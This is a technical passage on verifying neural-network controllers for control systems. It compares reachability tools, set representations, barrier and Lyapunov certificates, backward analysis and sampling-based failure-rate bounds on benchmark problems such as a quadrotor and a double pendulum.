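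An analyst can enclose the reachable set in a shape with more facets than a box has. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) presents Reach-LP, which first bounds each command between two linear functions of the measured state. For each chosen facet direction, Reach-LP selects the bound that pushes the next state farthest in that direction, then solves a linear program over the current set. Adding facets makes the sets tighter, but computation time grows in proportion to the number of facets.

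In two dimensions, the eight directions with coordinates −1, 0 or 1 give an octagon, with one facet per direction. Using all such directions in 12 dimensions would take 531,440 facets. Allowing at most two non-zero coordinates reduces this to 288, but each facet then constrains at most two variables together.

### Splitting the initial set

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Cutting each axis into four pieces gives 256 boxes in 4 dimensions and 16,777,216 in 12.

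Everett and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting on a plant with two state variables and a controller with two layers of five neurons. Without splitting, Reach-LP took 0.63 s, but its set had 849 times the area of the smallest box around the sampled states. With 16 boxes, it took 9.87 s and the ratio fell to about 21. The analysis could then prove a five-step reach-avoid claim that it had failed to prove without splitting.

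Everett and colleagues also applied Reach-LP to a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. Without splitting, the analysis took 4.89 s for 12 steps. Splitting each axis into four pieces would give 4,096 boxes, and at the same speed per box the analysis would take more than five hours. They recommend splitting particularly for sets that are large but have few dimensions.

The number of boxes needed depends on how many of the state variables are uncertain at the start. In the competition's navigation task, the state has four variables, but the robot starts at rest with a known heading, so CROWN-Reach only had to split the two position coordinates. It used 640 boxes (40 × 16) for the standard controller and 25 (5 × 5) for one trained to be robust, so the number also depends on the controller.

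### Neurons that a wide set leaves unstable

A neuron in the first layer receives w·x + b. Over a box with centre m and half-widths rᵢ, this value can differ from w·m + b by up to

|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.

A ReLU neuron is unstable if the value it receives can be either positive or negative. Suppose each input xᵢ can vary by up to rᵢ on either side of its midpoint mᵢ. A neuron with weights w and bias b is then unstable if the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ over all inputs is larger than |w·m + b|. Each uncertain input adds a term to this sum, so more neurons become unstable even if no single range gets wider.

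Suppose all weights are 1 or −1 and every input varies by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each neuron's value can then move by up to 0.4 in either direction with four uncertain inputs, and by up to 1.2 with twelve. If a layer has 100 neurons whose values at the centre are spread evenly between −4 and 4, about 10 are unstable with four inputs and 30 with twelve. By the formula for hyperplanes in the previous section, 10 neurons can cut a four-dimensional box into at most 386 pieces, while 30 neurons can cut a twelve-dimensional box into as many as about 194 million.

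The sum grows more slowly if the weights are smaller. Designers often start training with weights proportional to 1/√n, which makes the sum grow like √n instead of n. An input whose value is known exactly adds nothing to the sum. Networks with smooth activations have no unstable neurons, but a wider input range still makes their enclosures looser.

### Quadrotor and Double Pendulum

The competition's Quadrotor problem involves all of these difficulties except unstable neurons, since its controller uses sigmoid activations. The drone's three position coordinates and three velocities are uncertain at the start, while its angles and turn rates start at zero. The required altitude is between 0.94 and 1.06.

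Sasaki and colleagues report these 2026 results for Quadrotor and three problems with four state variables:

| Problem | States | Uncertain at start | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 boxes | unknown |
| Double Pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 4 | unknown | 67 s, 225 boxes | 825 s, 72 boxes |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 | 412 s | 135 s, 640 boxes | not verified |
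| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 boxes | 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach split each of the quadrotor's position coordinates into eight pieces and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. Splitting all six uncertain variables into eight pieces each would have produced 262,144 boxes. CROWN-Reach processed many boxes in parallel and averaged 3.4 s per box, so this would have taken about ten days instead of an hour.

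JuliaReach's proof for the smaller range, from −0.004 to 0.004, covers only 10⁻¹² of the initial volume, because each of the six intervals is a hundredth as wide as the original. Covering the rest with boxes of this size would take a trillion runs of about 10 s each, or more than 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but the developers give no results for sizes in between.

The difference between the tools probably comes from how they represent sets. After the first command, the drone's angles begin to vary too, but they are functions of the same six starting values. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can record these dependences, including curved ones. For this problem, JuliaReach used Taylor models that are only linear in the starting state, so any curvature went into the remainder. It also enclosed the network's output in an ordinary zonotope. These choices keep each run fast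 but may explain why the bounds were too loose.

CORA's failure on the Double Pendulum shows that fewer dimensions do not guarantee an easier proof. In this benchmark, two linked rods balance upright while the network applies a torque at each joint. The two angles and two angular velocities all start between 1.0 and 1.3, and for the less robust controller they must stay between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. CORA's result was inconclusive after 5.6 s. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 225 boxes (5 × 5 × 3 × 3), cutting the angles most finely, while JuliaReach used 72 (2 × 2 × 3 × 6) and cut the angular velocities more finely. JuliaReach took about 11.5 s per box, compared with 0.3 s for CROWN-Reach.

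The "more robust" controller has a stricter specification and violates it when all four variables start at 1.3. JuliaReach confirmed the violation in 0.4 s. In the Airplane problem, which has twelve state variables, three tools each found a violation in under 7 s. One violating run is enough to disprove a claim, so extra dimensions do not necessarily make disproving it slower, although they can make a rare violation harder to find.

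Dimension alone cannot explain why CORA failed on the discrete-time versions of Airplane and Attitude Control, although Akinwande and colleagues suggest, based on those failures, that its method does not scale with dimension. CORA proved the continuous-time claim for Attitude Control, which has six state variables, in 5.2 s, and the one for the quadrotor, which has twelve, in 33 s. None of the six tools in their comparison could prove the discrete-time quadrotor claim, which involves the same twelve variables.

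High dimension is more clearly a problem for the older tools OVERT and OvertPoly, which put the plant and controller into one mixed-integer program. Akinwande and colleagues note that the program for Airplane, which has twelve state variables and six commands, is too large for either tool. OvertPoly's grids also grow quickly with dimension. The rate of change of the quadrotor's north position depends on six variables, so a grid with ten values for each would have a million points.

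### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a safety score for every state instead of following a set forward. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) starts with a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe states, such as the signed distance to the unsafe set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest value l takes along a run from x between time t and the horizon T, under the worst disturbance. If V(x, 0) is positive, every run from x stays safe until T.

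For a discrete-time loop without disturbances, the analyst can compute V backwards from the horizon:

V(x, T) = l(x)

V(x, t) = min(l(x), V(F(x), t + 1)).

In the scalar loop from the third section, F(x) is 1.2x up to 0.5 and 0.6 above it. If states of 1.1 or more are unsafe, we can take l(x) = 1.1 − x. The lowest value on the initial set [0, 1] is 0.1, at x = 1, so the loop is safe from every state in that set.

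In continuous time, V satisfies a partial differential equation with an extra condition:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0,

where H is the smallest possible value of ∇V · f over the disturbances. It measures how fast the plant can move towards states with lower scores.

Programs usually solve this equation on a grid, and the memory and computing time they need grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per value, three variables take 4 megabytes, four take 400 megabytes, and six take 4 terabytes. Twelve variables would need 10²⁴ values, far more than any computer can store.

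For plants with few variables, the grid has several advantages. A larger initial set takes no extra computation as long as it lies within the grid, and the safe region can have any shape. If the controller reads the exact state, the program only evaluates the network at grid points, so unstable neurons do not matter. However, the solution between grid points is an approximation, and a strict proof needs a bound on its error.

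### Decomposition, intervals and coupling

If a twelve-variable system consists of four independent blocks of three variables, the analyst can solve four grids of a million points each instead of one grid of 10²⁴ points. This works only if the specification also splits into conditions on the separate blocks, or combines such conditions in a way the analyst can check afterwards.

A neural controller often prevents the system from being split into parts that can be analyzed separately, because it makes each command depend on every state variable. The quadrotor's network takes all twelve variables as input, so the closed loop can be coupled even where the plant's equations are separate.

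Sometimes the coupling runs in only one direction. In the cruise-control problem, the lead car brakes the same way whatever the ego car does, so the analyst can compute its three variables first. When analyzing the ego car's block, the analyst can then treat the lead car's position and speed as disturbances within known ranges. But the gap that the network receives then no longer has to match the actual gap. At the start, the analysis would include a case where the network receives a gap of 100 m although the cars are 80 m apart. The proof can still succeed if the safety margin is large enough to allow for such impossible cases.

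Interval methods scale well for the same reason and have the same weakness. The method of Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli described earlier tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so twelve variables require 24 bounds. The tool immrax, which builds on this approach, proved the six-variable cruise-control claim in 0.12 s, faster than the other three tools in the 2026 competition. It has no result for either of the twelve-variable problems.

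A two-variable loop shows how much coupling these methods can tolerate:

x′ = 0.5x + ky

y′ = 0.5y − kx.

Each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(0.25 + k²), so every run converges to the origin if k is between 0 and 0.866. If the analysis keeps a separate range from −r to r for each variable, the next range extends from −(0.5 + k)r to (0.5 + k)r, which is smaller only if k is below 0.5.

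With k = 0.7, the true distance falls to about 5% of its starting value after 20 steps, while the computed range becomes 38 times as wide. A star set would represent the reachable states of this linear loop exactly. Tilted polyhedra can also help, and immrax has a second algorithm that uses them, but the analyst has to find facet directions that suit the coupling, which is harder when many variables interact.

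### Controllers that read camera images

A controller that reads images can have thousands of inputs even if the plant has only two state variables. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. The controller reads an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, which gives it 128 inputs. Cutting each pixel's range in half would already give 2¹²⁸ boxes, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

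A safety proof for a controller that uses camera images must specify which images it covers, and even unlimited computing power would not solve that problem. An analyst can give a range for a position or a speed, but for images would have to define every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway from a given position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical model covers the range of images a system might encounter. Letting each pixel's brightness vary within a range around its value in one photograph accounts for sensor noise, but usually not for skid marks or a change in lighting.

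Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, its heading error θ, and two latent variables between −1 and 1, which represent other differences in appearance, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining this generator to the controller produces a network with four inputs instead of 128, so the analyst can apply the methods for ordinary state-based controllers.

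Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. During training, the generator produced an image for a given state, and a second network tried to distinguish it from the simulator's images. Most verification tools could not handle the generator, a convolutional network, so the team trained a smaller ReLU network to copy its output.

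The controller estimates p and θ from the image and sets the steering angle to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The proof divides the states into rectangular cells, bounds the steering angle in each cell, and lists every cell the aircraft could enter next. It shows that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds.

This proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real image may not be one of them. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Small distances are encouraging, but the training images come from one simulated stretch of runway, so the distances provide no bound for rain, another runway or an unexpected vehicle. A controller whose output changes steeply with its input could also respond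 differently to two images that are very close.

A stronger argument would need two further bounds. If every real image were within a distance δ of a generated image for the same state, and the controller had a Lipschitz constant L, the commands for the two images would differ by at most Lδ, and the analyst could treat this difference as a disturbance. Analyzing the network can provide L, but no finite sample of images can prove that δ holds for every image the camera will see.

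The method of Katz and colleagues also overestimates the reachable set. At every step, it combines any state in a cell with any command in the range for that cell, then covers the result with whole cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both errors by adding the plant to the combined network, which keeps each state linked to its command, and by unrolling several steps before covering the result with cells again.

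One way to add the plant is to make it an extra layer for a bound-propagation tool, but the aircraft's equations contain tan φ, and the bound becomes infinite if the tool's range for φ reaches 90 degrees. Another is to compute exact star sets for the network and replace the plant with a linear model plus a bounded error. This avoids the infinite bounds but works only for ReLU networks of moderate size. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the new method's.

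The emergency-braking problem from the previous section uses images with 3,072 values, 24 times as many. The older method could not prove any state safe on this problem, but Cai and colleagues could prove some safe. Akinwande and colleagues report that the analysis of the convolutional controller took 374 GPU-hours. Each of the 3,868 undecided cells had passed 5,000 simulations without a violation.

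Unrolling increases the number of inputs again. The braking generator has four latent variables, which take new values at every step, so three steps have 14 inputs, two for the starting state and twelve for the images. Because the values at each step are independent, the scene can also change abruptly from one step to the next, and the analysis may fail because of image sequences that no camera would record.

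Each latent variable in the braking problem varies by at most 0.01 in either direction. If the generator was trained with values from −1 to 1, as in the taxiing study, these ranges together cover only 10⁻⁸ of the latent space. A proof would then cover very little variation in how the obstacle looks at each distance.

Lin and colleagues avoid modelling images by assuming that the state estimate is x + e, where x is the true state and the error e lies within known bounds. They treat e as an adversary, much like a disturbance, and run Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on the resulting loop. If the controller is a neural network, a verification tool bounds the commands it could give at each state for all allowed errors. The number of pixels then no longer matters, but the proof depends on the error bounds. Lin and colleagues note that one can always choose bounds wide enough to cover every error that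 occurs in use, though this makes the analysis looser. Testing can suggest how wide the bounds should be, but it cannot rule out an image that causes a larger error.

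## What can replace the exact computation, and what each replacement gives up

When the exact computation takes too long or does not apply, an engineer can retrain the controller so that looser bounds are enough to prove safety. Other options are to prove a condition on single steps instead of following whole runs, start part of the computation from the goal or the unsafe set, or accept a bound on the failure rate.

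### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easily a tool can verify them. Take the plant x′ = x + u, with x between −1 and 1, and the controllers

A: u = 0.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1)

B: u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x).

A and B both equal −0.5x on this interval, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The neuron in A is stable, and a zonotope analysis computes this range exactly. Both neurons in B are unstable. The parallel band around each has half-width 0.25, which the weights reduce to 0.125, and the two errors add up to 0.25. The computed next state is therefore 0.5x ± 0.25, which reaches 0.75. A tool could prove that the next state stays below 0.6 for A, but its result for B would be inconclusive.

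Ordinary training compares outputs at individual states, so it has no reason to prefer A. Set-based training passes a small set around each training state through the network, with the same kind of enclosure that a verifier uses. It then minimizes a loss such as

(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the centre) + τ · (size of the computed output set),

where the designer chooses τ between 0 and 1. The enclosure consists of matrix products and simple formulas, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to shrink the computed set.

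The robust controller in the competition's navigation task comes from set-based training. By the times in the previous section, CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the standard controller, and CROWN-Reach about six times as fast. JuliaReach verified only the robust controller. Set-based training therefore helped tools with different set representations, though by very different amounts.

The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes certified training, which builds the condition to be proved into the training loss. Suppose the condition is g(x) > 0 on a region. The training data are boxes that together cover the region, and the loss is the average of ReLU(−b), where b is the computed lower bound on g over a box. The loss is zero only when no box has a negative bound. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the program splits the box and trains on the halves.

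The usual alternative is to search for states that violate the condition and add them to the training data. Li and colleagues note that this approach often needs a specially designed starting network and can produce a network that is hard to verify. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, they report that verification was five times faster after certified training.

How much this reduces performance is less clear. Both navigation controllers meet the same specification, so the robust controller also reaches the goal square and avoids the forbidden square. But it may take a longer path or use larger commands, and verification times do not measure either.

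In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on seven simulated tasks with a loss that combined task reward and provable safety, although their guarantees are statistical. Other training methods earned more reward on several tasks, but their safety results on those tasks were very poor.

In their drone tasks, controllers from two competing methods had good safety guarantees over long horizons because the drones had learned to stay almost where they were, but these controllers earned very little reward. A penalty on the size of the output set encourages similar behavior, since a controller that always gives the same command has the smallest possible output set. A specification that includes reaching a goal guards against this.

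Retraining also requires permission to change the controller, and a proof about the retrained network doesn't help someone who must assess the one already installed.

### Certificates: one step instead of the whole run

A barrier certificate is a function h that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. For a discrete-time loop F with initial set X₀ and unsafe set U, it has to satisfy three conditions:

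h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀

h(x) < 0 for every x in U

h(F(x)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0.

The first condition puts every starting state in the set where h ≥ 0, the second keeps unsafe states out of that set, and the third makes the set invariant, so no run ever reaches an unsafe state. The conditions involve only one application of F, so checking them takes the same work whether the guarantee covers ten steps or an unlimited number.

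For a continuous-time loop dx/dt = f(x), Li and colleagues use the condition

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

with α > 0. The value of h may fall along a run, but it stays at or above h(x₀)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

A Lyapunov function V proves that runs converge to an equilibrium x*, a state at which the loop stays put. It is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

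V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value.

The coupled loop from the previous section, x′ = 0.5x + 0.7y and y′ = 0.5y − 0.7x, has the Lyapunov function V = x² + y². The cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies V by 0.74. If both variables start between −1 and 1, V starts at 2 or less and never rises, so x never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. This single calculation proves that x < 1.5 at every future step. When x and y were tracked as separate ranges, the ranges became 38 times as wide after 20 steps.

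The inequality must hold at every state in the region, and checking sample points is no safer than relying on test runs. For the spiked controller from the first section, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value from every starting state outside the thin strip, so a check at a thousand evenly spaced points, all of which miss the strip, would find no violation.

Proving the inequality over a region is again a verification problem. The network to analyse now contains the controller, one step of the plant and, if the certificate is a network too, V itself. Li and colleagues solve it with branch and bound, but α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and a region such as {x : V(x) < ρ} is usually not a box. They therefore place a box B around the region and check that every x in B satisfies one of two alternatives:

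- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region.
- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and F(x) is in B.

F(x) must stay in B because V may also be small outside the box, where nobody has checked the inequality. If the check succeeds, every run that starts in B with V < ρ stays there and converges to the equilibrium.

Near the equilibrium, both sides of the inequality approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds fail to prove it and splitting could continue forever. To avoid this, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or leave out a small set around the equilibrium. If they leave out the set, the proof shows that runs enter it and stay there, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

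The method also covers disturbances. Suppose a disturbance w can add at most ψ(w) to the bound on V, and ψ(w) never exceeds m. From a state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + m. If m ≤ κρ, this is at most ρ, so the run stays in the region.

A control barrier function requires only that, at each state, at least one permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. Proving this does not show that the network would choose such a command, so the machine needs an additional filter to replace any commands that violate the condition.

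A certificate removes the time horizon but not the other obstacles. It must cover every state that the system's runs pass through, and this region is often much larger than the reachable set at any one step. More neurons are then unstable, and the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension. Someone also has to find the certificate, commonly by alternating between a learner that trains a candidate network and a verifier that returns states where the candidate fails. The closed-loop system may be safe even if this method never produces a valid certificate.

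Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, show how a stronger claim can make the check harder. For plants with random disturbances, they want to prove that a run reaches its target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least p. The certificate V is non-negative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Its expected value falls at each step until the run reaches the target. A run therefore enters the unsafe set before reaching the target with probability at most 1 − p, since otherwise the expected value of V would exceed 1.

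For p = 0.999999, the certificate V must rise from 1 to 1,000,000 between the initial and unsafe sets. If the sets are one unit apart, V's slope must be at least 999,999 somewhere. The verifier divides the states into cells, computes the expected decrease in V at each cell's centre and subtracts a margin to cover the rest of the cell. This margin is proportional to a bound on the slope, so a steep certificate needs tiny cells to keep the margin small. In six dimensions, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 64.

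Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and tighter bounds on the slopes, they verified claims with probabilities up to 99.9999%. The probability is over the disturbances during a run, and the guarantee holds from every starting state.

### Working backwards from the goal or the unsafe set

Inverting a ReLU network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. A neuron outputs zero for every negative input, for example. In the earlier scalar loop, where F(x) is 1.2x for x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.6 for larger x, only x = 0.25 leads to 0.3, but every state from 0.5 upwards leads to 0.6.

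A predecessor set can also break into many pieces. Under the tent map, the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 has two separate predecessor intervals, and their number doubles with each further step backwards. A backward analysis also has to consider every earlier state the machine might have been in, and far more neurons are unstable over that region than over the small initial set where a forward analysis starts.

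Akinwande, Katz and colleagues write in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly. In their later FABRIC paper (March 2026), they approximate the solution for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers.

The algorithm encloses the states that may enter an unsafe set, starting from the whole operating domain. In each round, it encloses the plant's equations over the current domain and encodes these enclosures and the controller in a mixed-integer program. Solving the program gives the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which a run could enter the unsafe set. These values define a box that becomes the next round's domain. The enclosures are tighter on a smaller box, so the next box is usually smaller still. In the experiments, the algorithm stopped after ten rounds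 or when a round shrank the box's volume by less than about 1%.

Akinwande and colleagues compared this with an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, over five backward steps. For the largest controllers, the volumes of the enclosing boxes and the computing times were:

| Problem | HyBReach-MILP | New method, one round | New method, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.144 in 1.4 s | 0.166 in 2.5 s | 0.042 in 6.7 s |
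| Unicycle | 1,820 in 4,740 s | 151 in 101 s | 42 in 1,611 s |
| Attitude control | 373,000 in 2,257 s | 25,700 in 146 s | 125 in 627 s |

Part of the difference comes from the time limit. HyBReach-MILP often reached it on the two harder problems and then returned the loose bounds it had found by then.

For a reach claim, every state in the computed set must reach the goal, even if the set leaves out other states that also do. The most successful variant in the paper first guesses such a set and then tries to prove the guess correct. It samples states from an outer box, tests which of them lead into the goal, and finds a large box inside the convex hull of the successful samples. It then computes a forward over-approximation from this box. If the result does not lie entirely inside the goal, the algorithm tries a smaller box. This forward check prevents a false proof even when sampling produces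 a bad guess.

For a horizon of T steps, FABRIC computes F steps forwards from the initial set and B steps backwards from the goal and unsafe sets, with F + B = T. The reach claim holds if the forward set at step F lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal. The avoid claim holds if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the forward set at step F contains no state that may enter the unsafe set in the remaining B steps.

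These are the times in seconds for the largest controllers, compared with a forward analysis using the older OvertPoly method:

| Problem | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One forward analysis answers both questions, so the fair comparison is between its single run and FABRIC's total time. For unicycle, FABRIC took 2,928 s and the forward analysis took 794 s, so FABRIC took 3.7 times as long. It took about twice as long for attitude control and nearly eight times as long for TORA.

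Replacing only three of fifty forward steps saved a surprising amount of time on the unicycle problem. The forward method combines up to ten steps in one mixed-integer program, and FABRIC shortened the last of these programs to seven steps. Such programs can become much harder to solve with each added step, so the shorter final program may account for most of the time saved. If so, dividing the forward run differently might save some of that time without any backward analysis.

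The user must also choose F and B. Akinwande and colleagues leave automating this choice to future work. In their own experiments, they made at least three quarters of the steps forward steps because backward steps take more computation.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the specification when its start comes from a chosen distribution. Suppose an analyst simulates N independent runs and finds no violation. If p were greater than e, the chance of this happening would be

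(1 − p)^N < (1 − e)^N.

An analyst who declares "the failure rate is at most e" only after N clean runs therefore makes a false declaration with probability at most (1 − e)^N. The confidence in the method is 1 − (1 − e)^N. To reach a confidence of 1 − β, the analyst needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − e).

For e = 0.001 and a confidence of 0.999999, the test needs N = 13,809 runs. N does not depend on the number of state variables, the depth of the network, its activation functions or the horizon, although longer runs take longer to simulate. At one millisecond per run, the whole test takes 14 seconds. Hashemi and colleagues' deterministic test of a quadrotor controller with tanh neurons took about two hours for each of 64 boxes.

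Confirming a very small failure rate still takes many simulations because N grows in proportion to 1/e. Showing that a controller meets the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would take about 13.8 billion simulated hours without a failure, at the same confidence. If a processor core simulated one flight hour per second, a thousand cores would need more than five months.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to robustness scores. If r is the lowest score in N runs, then with confidence 1 − (1 − e)^N, at least a fraction 1 − e of all runs score r or higher. This gives a safety margin as well as a failure rate, and it works for any STL specification and any controller the analyst can simulate.

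They use the result to improve an existing controller. They first add random changes to its commands and check that the runs still meet the specification. A learning algorithm then chooses changes from the same range to improve performance. Finally, they sample runs again, now with the new controller, because the first test covered random changes rather than learned ones.

The bound also holds only if the analyst fixes the controller before drawing the test runs. If a controller fails, an engineer may repair it and test again with fresh samples, but each attempt is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. After a hundred attempts, each at a confidence of 0.999999, the overall confidence is about 0.9999. If the engineer tunes the controller to pass the old samples, testing on them again provides no guarantee.

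*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling while a drone is flying. In a simulated race, one drone must overtake another without entering the air disturbed by the other's rotors. The two drones have twelve state variables in total. The program samples states near the current one to decide whether to use a learned controller or switch to a slower planning method. It uses 158 samples for a failure rate of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. The paper's formula is general; for a simple pass-or-fail test, the derivation above requires only 66. Each decision still took 126 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms control step.

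### Conformal prediction and reachable sets

Simulated runs are only as accurate as the model that produces them. Conformal prediction can bound the model's error using data from the real plant, without assuming anything about the plant's equations or the model's form.

In split conformal prediction, the analyst first fits a model, then collects n further observations for calibration and measures the size of the model's prediction error on each. For a permitted miss rate α, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest error. A new observation then lies within q of its prediction with probability at least 1 − α.

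This works because the new score and the n old ones come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Ignoring ties, the probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, k is 901 and the probability is 901/1,001, just over 90%.

A safety claim about K steps requires all K predictions to be accurate in the same run. The simplest solution is to allow each step a miss rate of α/K, so that the total is at most α. With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, this stops working beyond 100 steps because k exceeds the number of scores. Alternatively, the analyst can give each run a single score, its largest weighted step error, so that one value of q covers the entire run.

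Ma and colleagues combine these bounds with reachability. They train a network to predict the plant's next state, run it together with the controller from a sampled start, and surround each predicted state with a region the size of its error bound. If none of these regions touches the unsafe set, the start passes. They test 2,000 starts this way. Let v be the fraction that pass. Their theorem gives the lower bound

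P(safe run) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where N is the number of starts and δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Their seven tasks include one with 72 state variables, six times as many as in the largest problems of the 2026 competition. Their trained controller kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps on a cart-pole task, while controllers from competing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

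However, with N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability is only about 83%, even if every start passes. Most of the shortfall comes from α, but reducing α would widen the error regions, so fewer starts might pass.

The theorem also assumes that the error regions are reliable for each starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over the starts, so the regions could be too small in one part of the initial set and too large in another. The analyst can avoid this assumption by subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, because a run can be unsafe only if its regions touch the unsafe set or the run leaves those regions. If all 2,000 starts pass, this gives about 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87, before allowing for the 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample.

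Calibration also applies only to the controller that produced the data. Another controller may bring the plant into states where the model's errors are larger, so retraining requires new calibration runs.

### What a low failure rate leaves open

A sampling guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Smith and colleagues say that their failure rates apply to the sampled states and not to the states that occur during a race, which also depend on the opponent.

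The difference matters most when an adversary can choose the starting state. The spiked controller would almost certainly pass 13,809 random runs, and the bound of one failure in a thousand would be true, but the adversary would make it fail every time.

For milder changes in the distribution, we can calculate how much of the guarantee remains. If no starting state is more than M times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most M · e. Suppose the test samples two variables uniformly, but both stay in the middle half of their ranges in use. Then M can be 4, and a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.004. With twelve such variables, M can be 4,096, and the bound exceeds 1. More dimensions can therefore greatly weaken the guarantee when the test samples the wrong distribution, even though they don't increase the number of samples needed.

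Sampling is useful when a proof is inconclusive, because an inconclusive proof guarantees nothing. JuliaReach's "unknown" result for the full quadrotor problem, for example, gives no information about how often the controller fails, whereas 13,809 runs without a failure would at least bound the failure rate for a stated distribution. That bound is still not equivalent to a proof of safety, because a low average failure rate is poor protection against an opponent or an unusual operating condition.

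An analyst can also combine proof with random testing. Clavière and colleagues proved their aircraft controller safe on 90.3% of the initial set, so any failure would have to start in the remaining 9.7%. If starts are evenly distributed and 13,809 random runs from that remainder were all safe, the failure rate over the whole set would be at most about one in 10,000, at the same confidence as before.
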